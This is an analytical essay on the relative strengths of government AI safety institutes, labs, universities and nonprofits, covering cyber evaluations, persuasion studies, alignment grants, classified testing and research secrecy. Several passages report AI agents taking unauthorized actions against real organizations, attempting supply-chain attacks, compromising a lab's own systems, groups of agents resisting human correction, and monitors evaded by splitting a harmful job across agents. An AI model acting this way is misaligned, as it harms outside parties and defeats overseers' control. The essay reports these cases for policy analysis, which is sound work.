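People usually credit government institutes with four advantages: knowledge of national security, access to competing labs, public legitimacy, and the power to bring others together. UK AISI has published enough to test each of these claims.

### Measuring how well Claude Mythos can hack

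When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous enough that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. UK AISI could check the company's claims because it had access to the model.

AISI began with exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

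A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

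A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

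The May study also estimated how quickly models are improving. UK AISI measured the length of its shorter tasks by how long a human expert takes to complete them. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The six longest tasks each take an expert at most 12 hours, and Mythos solved all of them on every attempt, so they were too easy to show its limit.

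The results support a narrower claim than the headlines about Mythos made. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and that its performance against well-defended networks was unknown.

A nonprofit could have done much of this work. METR had already done much of it for software tasks, and UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. METR had also tested Mythos Preview. University security groups know how to build practice networks, but few of them get to test a model before its release.

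The national security connection mattered more after the studies had produced results. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises businesses on cyber security, and the two have published joint guidance on using AI for defence. METR could send the same results to the agency but couldn't issue official advice. A state institute can also run classified tests. Neither published study seems to have required secret information, although it may have helped UK AISI choose its tasks.

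The state can also pay others to do this kind of research. UK AISI commissioned a randomized trial from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, which describes it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial tested 157 people on hacking challenges to find out how much AI helps attackers with modest skills.

### Access to competing labs

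UK AISI has run The Last Ones on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes its results easier to compare than the companies' own. Neither company would readily give the other an unreleased model, but an outside body can test models from both if each company trusts it not to pass on secrets.

AISI has also tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving AI systems. These monitors are proprietary, so an outsider can't reproduce them with an open-weight model. Testing them may be the best example of alignment-related work that suits a trusted outside body, since a company's staff may overlook weaknesses in a monitor they built, and a weakness that appears at two companies is probably a general problem.

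Government status may reassure a company's lawyers, but a nonprofit can also serve as the trusted body and get similar cooperation on some projects. For example, four competing companies took part in the nonprofit METR's pilot assessment.

Government status doesn't make a tester more careful either. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents against real people or organizations on the internet, spread over 10 of the test's 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, disclosed it, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). UK AISI deserves credit for publishing the failure, but it was investigating itself, as Anthropic had done the same summer.

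### Can AI out-argue a debating champion?

When a company reports how persuasive its chatbot is, readers may suspect it of advertising or of hiding a danger. A government body has no chatbot to sell, so persuasion research is a fair test of whether public legitimacy gives government institutes an advantage.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

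| Who did the persuading | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching narrowed the AI system's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment. The AI system had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

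Its advantage seems to have come from how many factual claims it could make, around 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

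Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

A university could have done this study, because the models were commercial products and the bonuses for individual conversations came to only about £28,000 across the three groups that received them. Universities in effect did part of it. Five of the eight authors work at UK AISI, but three of those five are also at Oxford, and the remaining three authors are at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

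The institute's legitimacy may not have helped much either. Universities are as unlikely as governments to sell chatbots, and some people will be warier of a government than of a university studying how to change political opinions. A state institute's name counts for more with other officials, who have to decide whether to act on the result.

### Bringing governments together

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within about a week, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, reporting that the model was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Kimi K3's weights are open, so a nonprofit with enough computing power could have tested it without anyone's permission. But a joint finding is harder for either government to dismiss, and officials don't have to choose between two tests with different methods.

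UK AISI also belongs to an international network of institutes that met in Seoul the same month to agree on good practice in evaluation. Academics hold workshops on evaluation too, but they can't commit their governments to sharing access to models, as Britain and the United States agreed to do in 2024.

Such agreements depend on both partners continuing to take part. The US centre stopped publishing its research in 2026, so a joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3 may be harder to repeat.

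### The Alignment Project

Governments can also pay for alignment research without hiring the researchers. UK AISI opened The Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. The institute sought research on stopping AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and on designing systems that wouldn't try. It grouped its research questions by discipline and invited people from fields such as economics, cryptography, complexity theory and cognitive science.

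UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. By then, other contributors had raised the fund to £27 million.

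If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, about 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average in 2022 and early 2023. That can pay for a small team for a couple of years. But The Alignment Project accepted at most 7.5 percent of applicants, compared with 37 percent at the Long-Term Future Fund, and took about five months after the deadline to announce the winners. The program therefore suits a salaried professor better than someone who relies on grants for income.

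The Alignment Project's £27 million fund is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the biggest private funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The fund is about three times that size, though it covers more than one year. ARIA, another British state funder, has committed £59 million to a separate programme called Safeguarded AI.

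One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect what people do and reveal. They plan to apply this work to AI systems, including to what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Current training methods produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli's method is meant to make the outcome follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers could steer it.

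LawZero also received a grant for Scientist AI. It already had about $30 million from donors, so the public money probably made less difference to LawZero than to the economists, who might never have worked on alignment without it. A state fund seems most useful for attracting established specialists from other fields, because a respected government grant is easier to explain to a head of department than a donation from a movement the department may not know.

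A private foundation could have run the same competition but might have struggled to assemble the same backers. The backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

UK AISI has a conflict of interest because it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and also takes their money for its grants. OpenAI says it doesn't choose the projects, and the money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's testers. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a company angry about a test result could decline to contribute again.

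Few results are available yet. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is a stage between a model's basic training on text and its final training as an assistant, and researchers hope that teaching good values at this stage will make them last. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published on this approach, so at least some of the money supports outside checks on methods the labs are already exploring, not only unusual theory.

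Bergemann and colleagues published a paper in 2026 on how to encourage honesty and obedience in AI systems whose preferences and abilities are unknown. The paper closely matches the subject of their grant, but the grant may not have paid for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cited it within months, which shows that alignment researchers noticed the economists' work but not that the work has solved anything yet.

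The fund's future is uncertain, and state funding can be as irregular as private philanthropy. In February 2026, UK AISI promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Who runs the American institute?

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, but he held the job for less than a week. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic.

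The best-known account comes from the Washington Post, which relied on anonymous sources. According to Slashdot's summary, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also cites the Post and adds that officials had only just realized he had worked there.

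The Commerce Department's version is milder. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still completing the hiring process. The accounts agree that he lost the post within days. The claim that Anthropic was the reason depends on the Post's unnamed sources, but it is plausible because the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance (Straight Arrow, *Third AI leader out in a year*).

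CAISI tests Anthropic's models, so there can be good reason to worry about a director who used to work at the company. The usual remedy is to keep the person out of decisions about that company. The objection to Burns seems to have been specific to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, since the reports don't mention any concern about Burns's time at OpenAI. UK AISI advertises that it has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If institutes rejected everyone with such experience, they would lose many of the people who know how frontier models work.

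Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, a scientist who had managed research at the Department of Energy and the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, and the administration didn't say why. NIST's director took over temporarily. The same month, the White House started a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI was not listed among the participants.

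By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety tests. In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and attention. The story presents both as possibilities, so it isn't evidence that anyone has altered a result. But while the tests are unpublished, outside researchers can't use them and the public can't use them to check whether the critics are right.

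The British institute has been steadier. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Labour changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, but the institute has continued to study misalignment and ways of monitoring AI systems. Its stability still depends on ministers because no statute protects it.

Government institutes therefore look better suited to work that produces results quickly, such as testing a model over a few weeks, than to a ten-year theoretical programme. A state that wants the longer programme can pay a university to do it, because a grant contract is harder to cancel after an election than an internal project.

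### Goodwill and pay

UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. If a company stopped sharing its models before release, the institute could still test them afterward, but it would lose the early warning that makes its results most useful to defenders.

UK AISI has not avoided unwelcome findings so far. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, it published the result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late to inform public debate about the launch.

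American companies may feel less free to refuse when the Commerce Department's testing centre asks for a model. In June 2026, according to Straight Arrow, the department made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign users. The restrictions lasted almost three weeks. This gives companies a reason to agree to the centre's requests, but also a reason to tell it no more than they must.

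The EU can compel a company to hand over a model, but its legal powers don't give it the skill to test that model. The AI Office already buys some of that expertise under a contract with METR, a nonprofit. The Commission's powers were only a few months old at the end of 2026, so it is too early to say how well this will work.

Every public institute also has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier lab. It has still hired senior staff from labs, which suggests that some people will accept lower pay for early access to models and a chance to influence policy.

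The US centre has much less to offer. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, its $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. It would then have to choose between testing new models from several companies and doing its own research.

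## Which safety work needs secure or classified settings?

Most safety research doesn't need a classified facility. CAISI, a US government institute, can arrange to test an AI model in one, which a university or charity usually can't do. Researchers keep safety work secret for four reasons, and the right place for the work depends on which reason applies.

Some tests need classified knowledge. A tester checking whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon has to recognize a correct answer, and most people who can aren't allowed to discuss it with an AI company. Other work starts from public knowledge but produces something that would help an attacker, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Some studies use the weights of a closed model, which a rival or foreign government might try to steal. And some results have a large capability externality, meaning they would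 also help someone build more powerful AI.

| Reason for secrecy | Most suitable setting | What researchers can usually publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test needs classified knowledge | A government laboratory, or outside staff with security clearances | How the test worked and the overall scores |
| The result would help an attacker | A restricted team at the lab that can fix the problem | Success rates at once, and more detail after the fix |
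| The study handles valuable weights | A restricted team at the lab, with outsiders using a controlled interface | Almost everything except the weights |
| The finding has a large capability externality | A small nonprofit that doesn't publish by default | The question, and whether the approach worked |

Classified knowledge matters mainly for tests of misuse. Researchers don't need it to study whether a model has hidden goals, so alignment researchers are more likely to worry about keeping model weights secure and about their work also advancing AI capabilities.

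### Testing Claude on nuclear questions

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet. Its staff tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The news site Firstpost reported at the time that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any findings, given the nature of the work.

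After a year of tests, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. They still had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they used artificial conversations. Anthropic describes the procedure:

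1. NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
3. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons-related, a far higher share than in real traffic. In a hypothetical test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would be harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent could flag none of them by chance. If 10,000 people discussed nuclear subjects with Claude and 10 of them meant harm, even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce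 about 100 false alarms and only 9 or 10 correct ones.

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running on a limited amount of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

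Anthropic could safely have published more, including the number of prompts in each group and the false-alarm rate in real use. Publishing the list of warning signs would have been unsafe, because someone planning a weapon could use it to avoid detection. NNSA also had a good reason to withhold detailed results on particular models until Anthropic had a defence, because those results might have shown people which model to ask for help. Other developers can still benefit, because Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body.

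### Secret tests of hacking skill

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Staff from elsewhere in government can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). By May 2026, it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. It can also draw on ten national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024). Very little of what the taskforce learns becomes public. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier agreements with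 Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The following month, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, a leading role in testing models' hacking skills. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorize any licensing requirement.

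The White House doesn't plan to publish the details of the scheme. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that nobody approves medicines by a secret method. But it also argues that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

That is a good reason to hide the test questions and any weaknesses that a model finds in real systems, but a poor reason to hide who takes part. Yet the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The secrecy has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, reported by Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, which also covers criticism of the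 framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) includes two very different accounts of one test. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, though it couldn't necessarily exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Warner's account is much more alarming, and people without access to the results can't tell which is closer to the truth.

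Evaluators can be more open about hacking tests. UK AISI published how often Mythos completed simulated attacks and how far it got when it failed. Those numbers would do little to help an attacker with a real break-in, but other researchers can see how few attempts the estimates are based on.

The NSA both sets the American standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government contracts restrict these centres' outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

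This seems the best available way to use cleared outside staff. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres, so they would probably find it easier to contradict an AI company than to contradict the NSA.

### A biology trial in the open

Biology is at least as sensitive as hacking, yet researchers have openly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

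These percentages are consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76 finishing. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the aided completion rate runs from about a fifth of the unaided rate to nearly three times it. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable most beginners to finish the sequence, but weak evidence that the models made no difference. It is also weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

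Any reader can do this calculation because the results are public. If the team had reported only to a government office, officials might have heard that AI didn't help without learning that the conclusion was based on nine people.

For a trial like this, researchers can publish the models they used, the number of people who succeeded and the study design without giving anyone instructions to follow. They need to take more care with transcripts of the most helpful conversations and detailed accounts of how people overcame the hardest steps, which they could show to a few approved reviewers instead.

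Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, took a middle course with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. Even when models recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

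Scale published these findings but withheld the test data because, it said, models learn from tests that circulate widely, and their scores then mean little. A benchmark can therefore have a good reason to be secret even if none of its questions is dangerous. But outsiders can't check whether the questions and official answers are sound, which matters because Scale hopes to build similar tests for other parts of the government. Letting independent chemists inspect a random sample would solve most of this problem.

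### MIRI's private research

Capability externalities are the hardest to judge, because nobody knows in advance which theories will help people build stronger AI. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, explained the decision with two examples from mathematics.

Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI's work would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for the result of a calculation instead of a single number. It shows how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to share. Probability theory has little obvious connection with recognizing cats in photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

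Soares accepted that this danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to producing powerful AI, because MIRI's theories then probably wouldn't affect anyone's capabilities in time. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

Soares's other reasons were about how people think. MIRI's researchers noticed that they held back from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet assessed. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared without a long process. Soares also thought the half-finished ideas weren't much use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. These are better reasons for delaying publication than for keeping a finished result private, and a university theorist can also work in private for a year before showing anyone a draft.

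Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism from visitors, and show donors that its work deserved support. It would also lose some chances to help researchers elsewhere, but this didn't worry him much because few of them seemed to benefit from MIRI's early ideas.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year and wrote that research had "continued apace". Readers couldn't check this because MIRI withheld the technical details, though they knew that it was looking for new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than ordinary machine learning, and that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. The programme's failure, which MIRI acknowledged in 2020, doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since most ambitious theories developed in public fail too. But critics had no chance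 to find the problems sooner, and when an approach fails in private, other researchers don't learn to avoid it. Because the work was secret, outsiders also couldn't judge how dangerous it would have been to publish.

MIRI could have kept most of the benefits of privacy with fewer drawbacks. Soares wanted to preserve the option of sharing findings with other closed safety groups. If two or three outside theorists had read the unpublished work each year and reported publicly on whether it was making progress, donors would not have had to rely only on MIRI's opinion.

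### Is sensitive work safer outside a leaky lab?

Some people outside the labs argue that they, rather than the labs, should do certain sensitive research because labs leak. Secrets could get out through a spy, a hacker, an AI agent or an employee talking at a party.

In an invented example, each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. Hackers have a 2 percent chance of stealing it from a lab and a 10 percent chance of stealing it from a nonprofit with a smaller security budget.

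| Where the secret is | People who know it | Chance that it gets out within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lab that shares it widely | 200 | 87% |
| A restricted team at the lab | 10 | 11% |
| A nonprofit | 10 | 19% |

On these figures, the nonprofit is much safer than a lab that tells everyone, but less safe than a restricted team at the same lab. For a finding that would help attackers, the restricted team also has colleagues who can fix the problem. A restricted team also suits studies that handle weights, since the lab already has the weights and each extra copy is another target.

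Moving all of this work to the government wouldn't remove the security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could attract attackers if they collect sensitive details about models, and Mythos found flaws even in highly secure government systems.

The argument for working outside an AI lab is strongest for safety research that could also greatly advance AI capabilities, because a lab's managers can read even a restricted team's results and may have strong commercial reasons to use them. A nonprofit can keep the results from those managers, even if its computer security is somewhat worse. It still has to limit who knows the results and pay for competent security.

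Restricted teams also need protection from the lab's own AI systems. OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's systems in July 2026, so restricting which employees can open a file is no longer enough.

### The people secrecy excludes

US security clearances normally require citizenship and a background investigation that can take months. This limits who can check a classified result. The NSA, for example, can't ask a statistician who lacks a clearance to review a classified benchmark. Few people with clearances are also experts on language models.

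Rules meant to protect models can exclude foreign researchers from unclassified work too, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. According to Fortune (2026), it covered Anthropic's own employees who weren't citizens. Those employees presumably included some of the people responsible for making the models safe.

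Anthropic complied by shutting off the models for all its customers. In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take strong tools away from defenders without a good reason. An interruption of almost three weeks is only a nuisance for a long-term theory project, but it could take up most of the time an evaluator has before a release.

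Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with high clearances eventually stop learning from anyone who lacks them. He said they keep wondering what the other person would think after seeing the secret material, so they stop listening to what that person knows.

This would be especially harmful in AI safety, where many leading experts work at companies and universities and have no clearance. Suppose a university researcher complains that a government benchmark uses too few attempts per model. An official who has seen the classified results might dismiss the complaint, even though judging it requires only statistics. Agencies could guard against this by having people without clearances review a test's method on artificial data, much as NNSA and Anthropic tested their classifier.

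### Who gets the strongest models?

Companies also limit access to some models that aren't classified. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It later offered Mythos 5 through the same programme. For most of its partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

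Safety researchers would have been turned down for access, even at a nonprofit with excellent security, because they don't make software that millions of people depend on. A small organization therefore takes a risk if it spends heavily on security certificates in the hope of getting access, since labs and governments may choose users for reasons other than security.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are for people whose legitimate work runs into cybersecurity restrictions. They might help researchers who study AI control and whose experiments the safeguards have blocked. But in mid-2026, a participant in a forum discussion knew of no equivalent for the restrictions on AI research. Those restrictions matter more to an evaluator trying to measure whether a model could automate AI research. A METR employee wrote that always having to test Fable with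 its safeguards on would seriously hinder such measurements. Evaluators can negotiate exceptions, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a university group has much less to offer a lab in return.

The government's trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Safety researchers might qualify, but the government has published no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. Those criteria should include testing models for misalignment.

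Researchers who want to study a model, and not just use it as an assistant, may need only a controlled interface to it. One researcher in the same discussion expects labs to build such secure interfaces anyway, because they will want to rely less on trusting their own employees. He thinks a lab could then give outside researchers a fifth as many accounts as it gives its staff without much extra risk.

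## Are some alignment problems neglected because no organization suits them?

To measure and report how often a frontier model misleads people in everyday use, researchers need the developer's logs and the freedom to publish an embarrassing result. Professors are free to publish but can't get the logs, and the lab employees who can get them need approval to publish. If many important problems are like this, hiring more people into the existing organizations won't help much.

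### The argument and how to test it

According to the argument from missing forms, some problems need an organization that has several features at once, such as access to models, patience and independence. If every existing type of organization lacks at least one of these features, nobody will work on the problem, even if everyone agrees that it matters.

An invented example shows how often a problem might have no form of organization that suits it. Suppose each of the six forms has an even chance of having any given feature, independently of its other features and of the other forms. The chance that no form has every feature a problem needs is then 18 percent if the problem needs two features and 68 percent if it needs four.

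But organizations can cooperate. In the same example, a single organization has all four features about 6 percent of the time, while a pair has all four between them about 32 percent. Cooperation is easy when both sides gain, as when a lab lends a professor computing power. The argument is most convincing for problems where cooperation is hard because the organization that controls something the work needs also has the most to lose from the result.

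A problem can also lack an organization even though a suitable type of organization exists. If nobody has founded a charity to study some topic, a donor can pay someone to found one. The argument that no type of organization suits a problem requires that even a well-funded charity, lab or university group couldn't do the work.

Most published claims are weaker than the claim that no organization suits a problem. Delaney and colleagues wrote that three topics might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them, because companies had little incentive to. Their claim is consistent with a university being able to do the work well.

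Three tests help to distinguish a missing form from an ordinary shortage:

1. Is the problem really underworked? Counts of papers miss what companies do privately.
2. Would work on it be tractable? If nobody knows how to make progress, it may be sensible to leave the problem alone for now.
3. Does the gap persist where money and ideas are present? If researchers take up the problem as soon as someone offers grants, the obstacle was money.

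Five problems are plausible candidates.

| Problem | What labs lack | What outsiders lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions among many AI systems | A reason to take responsibility for harm that involves other companies' systems | Unreleased models from several companies |
| Systems that are safe by design | A reason to leave a method that already makes money | A tested alternative, and the means to build it at scale |
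| Harms visible only in usage data | A reason to publish bad news | The data |
| Shared software and long-run replication | Revenue from the work | Academic credit, and grants that last |
| Slow theory | A product that will use it soon | Journals that want it, or donors who will wait |

### Interactions among many AI systems

When automated systems interact, they can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. In 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly cut the value of US stocks by roughly a trillion dollars.

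Delaney and colleagues suggested why companies might avoid the subject. Responsibility is clear when one company's system fails, but unclear when the harm comes from several companies' systems. Testing such systems together could also raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets. These barriers aren't absolute, since the law often lets competitors cooperate on standards, and the leading companies already work together in the Frontier Model Forum.

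Public bodies now take the subject seriously. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes infrastructure and institutions for AI agents among its research priorities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gave the Australian government a framework for agents that work across organizational boundaries. Arb Research estimated that there were still only 20 to 25 researchers on the subject at the end of 2025.

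The problem looks tractable. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a result showing that even if each agent accepts human correction, a group of them can resist it. Another team found that monitors reading only one agent's record at a time miss a harmful job if someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different agent. Hackers had already used this tactic with Claude in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on these risks, so he has a stake in the subject's importance.

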